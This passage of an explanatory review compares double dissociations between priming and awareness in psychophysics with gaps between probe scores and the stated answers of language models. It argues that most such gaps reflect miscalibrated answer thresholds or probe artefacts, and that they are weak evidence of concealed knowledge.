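Priming increased with the delay in every case, at the same rate for visible and invisible primes. Over the delays at which identification got worse, priming still grew. A single source that helps both tasks therefore can't explain both results, and it would be hard to attribute the priming to a few primes that people glimpsed but failed to report.

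Researchers who want an invisible prime often make it fainter or shorter, but Schmidt, Haberkamp and Schmidt point out that this also weakens its effect on the response. Priming and visibility then fall together and seem closely connected, though the experimenter's manipulation may have created that connection. Vorberg and colleagues avoided this problem by changing visibility through the mask and its timing. Biafora and Schmidt have since made opposite trends in priming and visibility easier to produce by adjusting the contrast of the mask at each delay.

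A common explanation is that the prime sends a fast wave of activity through the visual system to the motor areas, while awareness depends on slower feedback between areas, which the mask disrupts. If so, the "two sources" are an early and a late stage in the processing of one stimulus. The proof allows this, because it shows only that one number can't determine both scores, and a signal's strength before and after the mask arrives is two separate numbers.

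### How yes-rates can imitate the pattern

Vorberg and colleagues could check whether people had identified the prime correctly. When researchers count only how often people say that they saw something, a shift in the criterion can produce a double dissociation from a single source of evidence. The definitions of d′ and c give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

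An observer with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 says yes to 69% of the stimuli and to 31% of the empty trials. The researcher then makes the stimulus stronger, so that d′ rises to 2, but shows it on only one trial in 21. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best c is now ln(20)/2, or about 1.5. With that criterion, the observer says yes to fewer than 1% of the empty trials and to only 31% of the stimuli, which is less than half the earlier hit rate even though sensitivity has doubled.

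A stronger stimulus should also produce more priming, so the researcher would see priming rise and reports of seeing fall. The observer had better evidence in the second condition and used it sensibly, but the researcher might announce a double dissociation between processing and awareness. Percent correct, averaged over the two kinds of trial, also falls, from 69% to 65%, while the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.92.

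The proof is valid, but the yes-rate in this example breaks the proof's assumption because it can fall while the evidence improves. The strength of the evidence and the criterion both changed, and a double dissociation in yes-rates may show only that. Before researchers infer a second source of information, they need a direct measure that a change in the criterion can't lower.

### Dissociations among measures of awareness

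Direct measures can also dissociate from one another. Vorberg and colleagues found that as the delay grew, people became better at detecting that a prime had appeared but remained at chance in judging its direction. Koster and colleagues later studied such differences systematically. They first asked people to describe in detail what they experienced when a black square or diamond (the prime) appeared for 24 milliseconds, followed by a larger square or diamond (the mask) for 108 milliseconds. From these descriptions they derived seven yes-or-no questions, including whether the prime seemed to come before the mask and whether it seemed to expand into it.

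In the main experiment, 24 trained observers answered these questions over six sessions, with delays between 24 and 84 milliseconds. They also tried to identify the prime's shape. On average, their d′ for shape fell as the delay increased and levelled off at about 0.5. Reports that the prime expanded into the mask declined in the same way. Reports of a dark prime, or of a prime that came before the mask, became much more common at longer delays. So did reports of rotation between the two figures, but only when the figures had different shapes.

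Most of these measures are rates of "yes" responses with no correct answer to score them against, so a shift in the criterion is harder to exclude here than in the identification task. But such a shift does not convincingly explain the reports of rotation, because an observer who became more willing to report rotation at long delays would have reported more of it whether or not the shapes matched.

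Observers could also have used the rotation to identify the prime, since a rotation seen before a square means that the prime was probably a diamond. Identification got worse while reports of rotation became more frequent, so Schmidt and Biafora conclude that the observers did not use this clue. Testing people only on shape can thus miss something that they report when asked about motion.

According to Schmidt and Biafora, double dissociations are contagious. Once one measure of awareness clearly rises and another clearly falls, any third measure that clearly rises or falls must form a double dissociation with one of them. If all the measures concern awareness of the prime, that awareness can't be a single quantity that each measure tracks more or less well. A theory that explains awareness by the strength of one process needs something more to explain the opposite trends. "Priming without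 awareness" is therefore too general a description of a result. Researchers have to specify what the awareness is of and how people reported it.

Two of the 24 observers became better at identifying the shape as the delay grew, and two were at chance throughout. Schmidt and Biafora advise against averaging people whose results show different patterns. The averages can form a double dissociation that occurs in no individual. Suppose identification and priming both depend on a single source of information, which a longer delay strengthens in one person and weakens in another. The first person gains 20 percentage points in identification and 5 milliseconds of priming, and the second loses 10 points and 25 milliseconds. On average, identification improves by 5 points and priming shrinks by 10 milliseconds.

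### Can one process explain the results after all?

The psychologists most critical of claims about unconscious processing have concentrated on patterns weaker than a double dissociation. In *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* (2021), Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo simulate people who have only one source of knowledge. Its strength, S, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. Performance is 100 × S plus noise, and the awareness score is 0.3 × S plus separate noise. By construction, nobody performs well without being aware.

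The simulated data nevertheless look like evidence for unconscious processing. People whose awareness score is close to zero perform well above chance. But their true awareness is close to 0.3, the group average. Most of them scored near zero because noise lowered their awareness score, and the noise in the performance task did not lower their performance as well. For the same reason, the correlation between the two scores is very weak. A line fitted to the data rises by about 30 units of performance per unit of awareness, while the true slope is 333. The line also predicts good performance at zero awareness, which many researchers have taken as a sign of a second process.

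Real measures can be about this noisy. In one memory experiment, the awareness test had a reliability of 0.15, so scores on one half of the test hardly predicted scores on the other half. In studies of how people learn to find targets in repeated displays, with over 1,400 participants in total, the correlation between performance and awareness was 0.04. Correcting for unreliability raised the estimate to 0.10, and values up to about 0.23 remained plausible.

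These simulations are a serious objection to selecting "unaware" people or trials after the experiment, but not to a double dissociation between averages over everyone tested. Noise that averages zero can hide a common trend or flatten a correlation, but it can't make the expected value of one score fall while S is rising. Shanks and colleagues accept this, writing that a manipulation that improved performance while reducing awareness would be "extremely hard to explain" with a single construct, and they cite Biafora and Schmidt's work as an example. They still recommend using several measures of each kind and explicitly comparing models, because researchers can learn little about the underlying processes from a pattern in two scores.

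Another objection concerns the assumption that both measures rise with the source, called weak monotonicity. Merikle and Joordens showed people a masked word, RED or GREEN, before a row of red or green symbols whose colour they had to name. People normally respond faster after a matching word. When most of the words were misleading, people learned to expect the other colour and responded faster after a mismatch, but only if the mask was weak enough for them to see the word. With a strong mask, the normal advantage for matching words remained. Schmidt counts this as a special case of a double dissociation, because the advantage for matching words falls as visibility improves. But conscious information alone could produce the same reversal. A faint impression of the word might produce the normal effect, while a clear one might let people use their strategy. The advantage would then fall as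 conscious information increased, which would violate weak monotonicity.

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires at least three conditions, with the two measures moving in opposite directions between some of them and together between others. A single source that raises one measure and lowers the other could explain only the opposite movement, and a source that raises both could explain only the joint movement. Reversed association therefore excludes a single source even if nobody knows in advance whether it helps or hinders each task, provided that its effect on each task is always in the same direction.

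The arrow experiments pass this test. With long primes and long masks, identification first fell and then rose, while priming grew throughout. The other pairings also make it unlikely that seeing the prime reduced its effect, since priming was just as strong for primes that people identified almost perfectly. The argument still needs some assumption about the shapes of f and g. If both could rise and fall freely, a single source could reproduce any finite set of results, because each condition could have its own value of s with any pair of scores assigned to it.

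*Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection* (Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer, 2024) reports that Meyen and colleagues find a dissociation convincing only if the indirect effect is clearly larger than the direct one. This requirement makes sense when researchers compare a reliable priming effect with an awareness score that is not significantly above chance. Suppose primes change response times by 20 milliseconds, and response times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation gives a d′ of 0.25. An unbiased observer who identified the primes with the same d′ would be correct 55% of the time. A test of 40 trials could not reliably distinguish this from guessing, whereas thousands of response times would easily reveal the priming. The researcher might then report unconscious priming, even though both measures contained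 equally little information about the prime.

But the demand applies to sensitivity dissociations and depends on their assumptions. The result also depends on how researchers convert response times into d′. Some split the times at the median and treat fast and slow as two kinds of answer, which discards information. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer prefer to calculate d′ from the distance between the two distributions of response times, after limiting the influence of extreme values. A double dissociation needs no conversion, since it depends only on whether each score rises or falls. The indirect effect can rise while the direct one falls, even if the indirect effect is smaller in every condition.

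Finally, the two sources could both be conscious or both be unconscious, as Schmidt concedes. In the illusion of lightness, both seem to have been conscious. Stein and Sterzer say that researchers have to justify the labels "conscious" and "unconscious" before they look at the data. The arrow experiments support the usual labels only if identifying the prime's direction is a good test of being aware of it. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the proof and still deny that the priming was unconscious.

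### Two patients or one manipulation

Neuropsychologists use the term "double dissociation" for a different comparison. One patient has damage to one part of the brain and does badly at task A but normally at task B. Another has damage elsewhere and does the reverse. The first patient alone would not be enough, because A might be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. The second patient rules this out. Many neuropsychologists have gone on to infer that A and B depend on separate systems in the brain.

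Shanks and colleagues regard this inference as too strong, and among the evidence against it they cite work by David Plaut from 1995. Plaut damaged a single artificial neural network that had no separate modules and still obtained double dissociations. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two groups of units, x and y, both contribute to both tasks, and that each group has a strength of 1 before any damage:

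A = 0.6x + 0.4y

B = 0.4x + 0.6y

Halving x lowers performance to 0.7 on task A and 0.8 on task B, while halving y lowers it to 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B. The first damaged network is better at B and the second is better at A, although no unit serves only one task.

This is a strong objection to inferring modules, but it doesn't refute the psychophysicists' proof. The network doesn't have a single source in the proof's sense, because its scores depend on two numbers, x and y. If damage reduced only one overall strength that helped both tasks, no pair of lesions could reverse the order of the scores.

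It is also safer to assume that f and g stay the same in psychophysical experiments than in patient studies. Two patients may have differed before their injuries, and may have since learned different ways of coping with the same task. A psychophysicist can present both conditions to the same person in one session, in random order, so that the person can't prepare a different strategy for each. This makes it more reasonable to attribute the opposite changes to the manipulation, but no more reasonable to place the two sources in separate parts of the brain.

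## How a probe differs from the measures used in psychophysics

The psychophysicists' method seems to carry over easily to language models. The model's report corresponds to the direct measure, because it answers a question about the input. The probe corresponds to priming, because it can detect a property of the input that the model fails to report. If a change to the prompt raised the probe's score and made the reports worse, the result would resemble that of the arrow experiments by Vorberg and colleagues.

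In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2025), He, Nie and colleagues asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" or "Mice was hurting a waiter". On questions of syntax, the models averaged 56.1%, while probes on their last layer scored 97%. He and colleagues treat the probe's score as the models' linguistic competence and the answers as mere performance, and suggest that the probe could serve as the ground truth.

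Their comparison breaks Schmidt's rule that the two tasks should match. The model has to compare two sentences and give the number of the better one, while the probe classifies one sentence at a time. A model that distinguished the sentences perfectly but mixed up their numbers would fail its task, while the probe would still pass. Matching the tasks better would fix this, but a probe score still wouldn't be a kind of priming.

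### Labels the model never had

When a misleading arrow slows someone's key press, the person's own nervous system produces the delay, and the experimenter only measures it. Priming therefore shows that information about the arrow's direction affected the person's behavior.

A probe score doesn't show this. The researcher fits the probe to labels that the model never had, and fitting it doesn't change the model's output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's performance as a function of the classifier, the model, the data used to train the model and the data used to train the probe.

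The nearest thing to priming in a model is an effect on its output. A hint in the prompt might change the answer, or it might shift the logit margin without changing the answer. Researchers can measure either effect without a probe.

### Why an ideal decoder can't do worse than the answer

In the arrow experiments, the same person names the prime and presses the key, but doesn't produce one response from the other. A model, however, computes its answer from its internal states, so the input to a probe of those states contains all the information that went into the answer. Villuri and colleagues turn this into a short argument. Let V be the property in question, such as whether a conclusion follows, h the final state at the last position, m the logit margin and A the answer.

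1. The model computes m from h and A from m, so A = r(h) for some fixed function r.
2. Take any rule g for guessing V from the answer. Its guess is g(A) = g(r(h)), so it is also a rule for guessing V from h.
3. Someone who sees h can therefore use every rule open to someone who sees only A, and many others besides. The best rule for h is at least as good as the best rule for A.

The same point holds for mutual information, I, which measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

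I(V; h) ≥ I(V; m) ≥ I(V; A)

This is the data-processing inequality. It still holds if the model samples its answer from its probabilities, since the random draw adds no information about V. For the model that always answers yes, I(V; A) is zero, so any information about validity in h creates a gap. A gap in favour of a good decoder is therefore expected and needs no special explanation such as concealment.

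A language model computes its internal states from the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that the states of BERT, an older language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences produce the same states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models give different texts different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues also found no two texts with the same states in billions of comparisons on six models, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the states.

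An ideal decoder of all the states could answer any question whose answer follows from the text. If a prompt contained a 30-digit number, the decoder could tell whether the number was prime, even if the model had done no arithmetic. The decoder would be more accurate than the model's answer, but the difference would not be evidence of what the model had worked out.

### How a real probe can lose

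No researcher has an ideal decoder. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the states determine a single input, but that this input is hard to compute efficiently. A linear probe can miss much simpler information. Suppose a state has two entries, each +1 or −1, and V is true when they are equal. Any weighted sum of the entries ranks true cases above false ones only half the time, so the probe's AUC is 0.5. A later layer could still combine the entries into one number that depends on whether they match, and the model could then answer perfectly.

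Processing can make information easier to use even though it can't add any. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures what a decoder can learn from a limited set of examples, and proves that the data-processing inequality fails for this quantity. *Conditional probing* (2021) likewise concludes that researchers should measure information that a chosen type of classifier can use, and how much of it the states add to a baseline.

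Most probes also read only one position at one layer. Later layers can bring in information from other positions, so a single early state doesn't determine the answer, and even an ideal decoder of that state could be less accurate than the model's report. In Villuri and colleagues' larger models, for example, the state at the last input position of layer 0 reflects only the last token of a fixed prompt, and a probe there scored exactly 0.5. The same models' margins had an AUC of about 0.98.

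The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will outperform a particular report. But researchers usually try many layers and publish results from one where the probe does well, and they train the probe on labelled examples that the model never gets. A sensitivity dissociation points to a second source only if the direct measure (the report) is at least as sensitive as the indirect one (the probe) to the information they share, and these choices make it likely that the probe is more sensitive.

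### Two readouts of one state

A double dissociation depends only on whether each score rises or falls, so it seems to avoid this problem. But it refutes only the hypothesis that both scores reflect a single source whose strength is one number. That was a serious hypothesis about human awareness, but it is hardly plausible for a language model, because the model's internal state at a single position contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two are enough to produce a double dissociation.

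Suppose that a state has two entries, x and y, and that each varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other. On average, true cases differ from false ones by an amount δ = (δx, δy). If a readout takes a weighted sum of the entries, and the squares of its weights add up to 1, its d′ is simply the same weighted sum of δx and δy. The report uses x alone, with weights (1, 0). The probe uses weights (0.6, 0.8). A change in the prompt then alters δ:

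| | δ | Report's d′ | Probe's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Condition 2 | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The report's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, while the probe's rises from 0.80 to 0.94. This is a true double dissociation, and a shift in criterion can't explain it. But both readouts still use the same single state, and neither readout has changed. A similar example exists for any two readouts whose weights don't point in the same direction, because some change in δ will raise one weighted sum and lower the other.

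Many researchers fit a new probe in each condition. In this example, the best linear probe has weights proportional to δ and a d′ equal to the length of δ, which is 2 in condition 1 and about 2.24 in condition 2. The probe and the report still move in opposite directions, but the probe is now a different measure in each condition, and the proof about double dissociations requires each measure to stay the same. Using one probe for both conditions avoids this problem, but in condition 1 that probe does worse than the report, so a researcher who had only the probe would underestimate what the state contained.

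Villuri and colleagues compared the two directions in real models. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the model's own readout direction and 2.28 apart along the direction of a probe trained on other logical structures. In a model with 4 billion parameters, both figures were 3.74. But the readout direction stayed far from parallel to the line between the two class averages. The cosine of the angle between them rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 (about 75 degrees) as the models grew. A direction at a wide angle can still separate the classes well if the states vary little along it.

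The angle between two directions doesn't show how well either works, and a double dissociation doesn't show whether the model has two sources of evidence in any interesting sense. It would be more informative to learn that some part of the model uses the direction the probe found, but a researcher first has to establish that the probe found something in the model at all.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

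A probe with enough capacity and enough training examples may learn to solve a problem that the model never solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes on the states of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The model can't have learned anything about random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

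A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and left its accuracy almost unchanged. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

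Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction behind this test. They argue that, in terms of mutual information, a probe that has learned the task is no different from a state that encodes the answer, so researchers should always use the best probe they can find. They accept the awkward consequence that probing may then have little to discover, because the sentence already contains all the information. For studies of gaps between probes and reports, their argument seems to favor weak probes instead, because a probe strong enough to work out the answer from a re-encoded copy of the text would be more accurate than the model's report regardless of what the model had computed.

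Belinkov observes that random tags suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's stated reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position does not indicate which of them succeeded. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

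### What the text already gives away

Even a selective probe may find only what a word count would find. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and trained probes to make the same judgement. On short chat messages, the probes' median d′ was 1.35. A classifier that used only the texts' word frequencies reached 1.73, and a probe on the average of the words' input vectors, before the network had processed them, reached 1.48. The models' answers failed to use available cues, but those cues could be found in the words alone, so the probe results are not evidence that the models had computed whether a human or an AI wrote the texts.

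The probes also depended on the kind of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to the chats, their median d′ was −0.46 in two sizes of one model, so they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Features typical of AI-written newspaper articles can thus be more typical of human messages in a chat. Testing a probe on held-out texts from the same collection would not have revealed this reversal. A probe that researchers describe as detecting authorship, truth or deception may instead detect something that happens to accompany it in one set of examples.

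Villuri and colleagues found an even simpler shortcut when they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Probes seemed to predict which conclusions would be correct, with an AUC of 0.818 in the 4-billion-parameter model under a strict definition of correctness. But a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.947. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their failures were visible in the text. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords, the grades also partly reflected surface features of the answer, which let a probe predict them. More careful grading cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

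The same researchers show how a probe can pass a stricter test. Some of their invalid conclusions swap the roles of two participants, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words. On these cases, a probe scored only 0.592 with the premises deleted and 0.915 with them present, so most of its success depended on something the model had computed from the premises and the conclusion together. On conclusions made invalid by a negation, the probe scored 0.933 even without the premises, so a high score there is much weaker evidence of such a computation.

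A further test used a puzzle in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of another ant's path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.5. With the moves included, a probe reached 0.704 on short paths but only 0.581 on longer ones.

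Some newer methods translate internal states into sentences, which look more like reports than a probe's score does. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* In both, a separate model receives the first model's internal states and answers questions about them, such as which currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. The better method averaged 64% on one model and 61% on another. When the researchers gave the separate model the original text instead of the internal states, it scored 64% and 68%.

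Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the states, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the translation method on most question types. When the translating model had learned facts that the model being translated had not, it tended to supply them. A fluent description of an internal state can therefore be a restatement of the prompt with the translating model's own knowledge added.

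### Reading unseen stripes from brain scans

Psychologists have a closer counterpart to probing than priming is. In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, Haynes and Rees (2005) showed four people stripes that tilted left or right. Each flash lasted 17 milliseconds, between masks of 167 milliseconds, and the sequence repeated for 15 seconds. The participants then had to say which way the stripes had tilted, and were correct 50.3% of the time.

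Meanwhile, a scanner recorded their brain activity. Haynes and Rees trained a linear classifier on part of each person's data from 100 small volumes of the primary visual cortex, and tested it on the rest. It identified the tilt from a single scan about 57% of the time, which was above chance for every participant. In a separate experiment with clearly visible stripes, accuracy was about 80%.

This is a probe-report gap in people, and it raises some of the same problems. The classifier learned from labelled scans, which the participants could not do. The information was also in the input, and a camera pointed at the screen would have identified the tilt perfectly. But a scanner shows researchers much less of a brain than they can see of a language model, where they have every number in the state. Each volume the scanner measures is a few millimetres across, while regions of cortex that respond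 most to similar tilts lie about half a millimetre apart, so the classifier had to find slight biases in a blurred record.

Haynes and Rees also argue that activity specific to a tilt can occur in the primary visual cortex without awareness of the tilt, so such activity is not sufficient for awareness. The evidence can support this conclusion, which requires the information to be present there and the participants to be unaware of it, but doesn't require them to use it. The location also matters, because the classifier could not reliably identify the unseen tilt from the next two visual areas. For evidence that unseen stripes affect people, Haynes and Rees rely on a traditional indirect measure. They cite earlier experiments in which stripes too fine to see produced aftereffects specific to their tilt.

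### Information that is present and information that behaviour uses

In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested whether patterns in brain scans are related to what people do. They could decode an object's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects. The pattern was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake, but only in the lateral occipital complex.

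In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) reserve the term "neural code" for features of brain activity that both carry information about a stimulus and are used by the animal to guide its behaviour. To find candidates, they look for features that predict both the stimulus and the animal's choice. In *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) developed a measure of the overlap between stimulus information and choice information, called intersection information.

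A similar check is easy to run on a model, because the logit margin is a graded version of its choice. The researcher tests whether, among the true cases, those with higher probe scores also have higher margins. In condition 2 of the two-entry example, a probe that read only y would have a d′ of 2, twice the report's. But among the true cases, its score would not correlate with the margin, because the report uses only x and not the information that the probe detects in y.

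The original probe, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, would correlate with the margin at 0.6, entirely because both depend on x. Most of the probe's advantage comes from y, so the correlation doesn't show that the report uses what the probe detects. Belinkov describes a similar experiment, in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on examples that all had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was useless for the models' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' states. Correlations alone can't show what a model uses. Panzeri and colleagues make the same point about neurons, and recommend changing the activity to see whether the behaviour changes, which is much easier in a language model than in a brain.

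## Gaps caused by a misplaced answer threshold

The claim that language models know more than they show usually rests on comparing a probe with some measure of the model's output. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answering trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

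Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. However, probes trained on one task rarely did better than output probabilities on another, which is evidence against a single internal signal of truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) adds that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, so an error based on a strong but false association produces internal states much like those of correct recall.

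Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more carefully in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They scored the answers with either a probe or the model's output probabilities, and defined the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. Knowledge measured by the probe was on average 40% higher than knowledge measured by the best output score. It was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama.

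One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. There were two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, making eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of calling each answer true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But the highest probability the probe gave was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

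A general tendency to say yes can't explain this result, because it would raise the scores of all the answers to a question together without changing their order. But only the probe had learned from labelled examples. The choice of question also matters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of 2,150 facts when given the preceding Wikipedia text. Without written reasoning, the same models failed on 25–33% of the facts when asked about them in differently worded questions. A better prompt may therefore get a model to state some knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe.

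### A verdict lost at the last step

In their logic task, Villuri and colleagues could trace the information all the way to the answer. They had made each invalid conclusion by changing the meaning of a valid one in a single place. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions and to another 503, all invalid, that the researchers had generated by fixed rules. It still answered yes when they reversed the order of the options.

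The probe's AUC was 0.964, but the model's logit margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe training or access to internal states. Valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than invalid ones. However, every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so this variation never changed the model's answer.

Signal detection theory predicts these results closely from the distance of 1.72 standard deviations between valid and invalid conclusions along the model's readout direction. If the margins form two equally wide bell curves:

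1. The AUC should be Φ(1.72/√2), or 0.888.
2. The midpoint between the curves is at least 4.6 widths above zero, since the spread of all the margins together is a little larger than the width of either curve. The centre of the lower curve is therefore at least 4.6 − 0.86 = 3.74 widths above zero, and the model should say no to fewer than one invalid conclusion in 10,000.
3. With the threshold at the midpoint, the model should be correct Φ(0.86) of the time, or 80.5%.

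To test the repair, Villuri and colleagues replaced the rule "yes if m > 0" with "yes if m > τ". As with the probe, they always tested τ on a logical structure they had not used to fit it. The best value was always close to 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

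Showing the model four worked examples raised accuracy to 81.9%. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did a little more than move the threshold, since they also changed the order of the cases somewhat (the margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79). But the jump in accuracy alone could be mistaken for evidence that the examples had taught the model logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins achieved, which suggests that the written steps added computation.

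The prompt strongly affects the threshold. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, with five models from three families. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as yes and no, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), reaching chance beyond about two standard deviations. The margin's AUC varied much less. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question therefore transferred only partly to another. It gave 77–83% accuracy when the two wordings had similar offsets and 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

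These experiments changed only prompts and decision rules, whereas Dong and colleagues used steering to shift the threshold inside a model. When they trained models to imitate their steered copies, the new criterion carried over to six unfamiliar benchmarks. The AUC stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and usually fell or stayed level for those that had been too willing. By contrast, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found across 168,000 trials that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, affected sensitivity as well as the criterion.

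### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUCs of the margin and the probe to find out why:

| Diagnosis | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealment | near 0.5 | high | only a method that uses internal states |
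| Absence | low | low | none, since there is no verdict to recover |

On the logic task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers are at chance but the margin's AUC is 0.887, so the main problem is miscalibration. Moving the threshold should therefore correct most of the answers, and it did. The probe's AUC is 0.964, about 0.08 higher than the margin's, which indicates a smaller amount of concealment that no threshold can remove. If the margin's AUC had been 0.50 and the probe's unchanged, the answers would have looked the same, but moving the threshold would only have exchanged one kind of error for another.

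On the maze task, a puzzle about an ant on a grid, the same model again said yes every time, but the diagnosis is different. On the longer paths, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the model's internal states held almost no information about the answer that a linear probe could detect. On the shorter paths, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. Under the equal-width model, the best threshold on the margin would give about 56% correct there, and the best threshold on the probe about 65%. Most of the little that the model had worked out was therefore missing from its margin. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had a much higher margin AUC on the maze task, 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

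### What remains after the repair

Larger models had less need of a new threshold on the logic task:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct when restricted to yes or no | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin's AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

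The largest model did worse than the middle one when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Villuri and colleagues note that reading the margin with a fitted threshold avoids this problem. Restricting the model to the two words while leaving the threshold at zero also avoids it, so this failure had little to do with the threshold.

The probe kept an advantage of about 0.01 in both larger models, and the confidence intervals only just exclude zero. It correctly judged 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was 95.0% against the model's 93.2%, so it must also have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right. Because the probe was trained on labelled examples, these results are weak evidence that the model conceals anything.

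Arbitrary labels caused a failure that a threshold cannot repair. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options, meaning that it ranked almost every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. The fitted threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but swapping the labels, for someone who knew about the reversal, would have given an AUC of 0.97. The model evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them.

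Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like, does not seem to be the only cause of a habit of saying yes. Before this training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4-billion-parameter model's was close to zero.

### Other tasks and larger gaps

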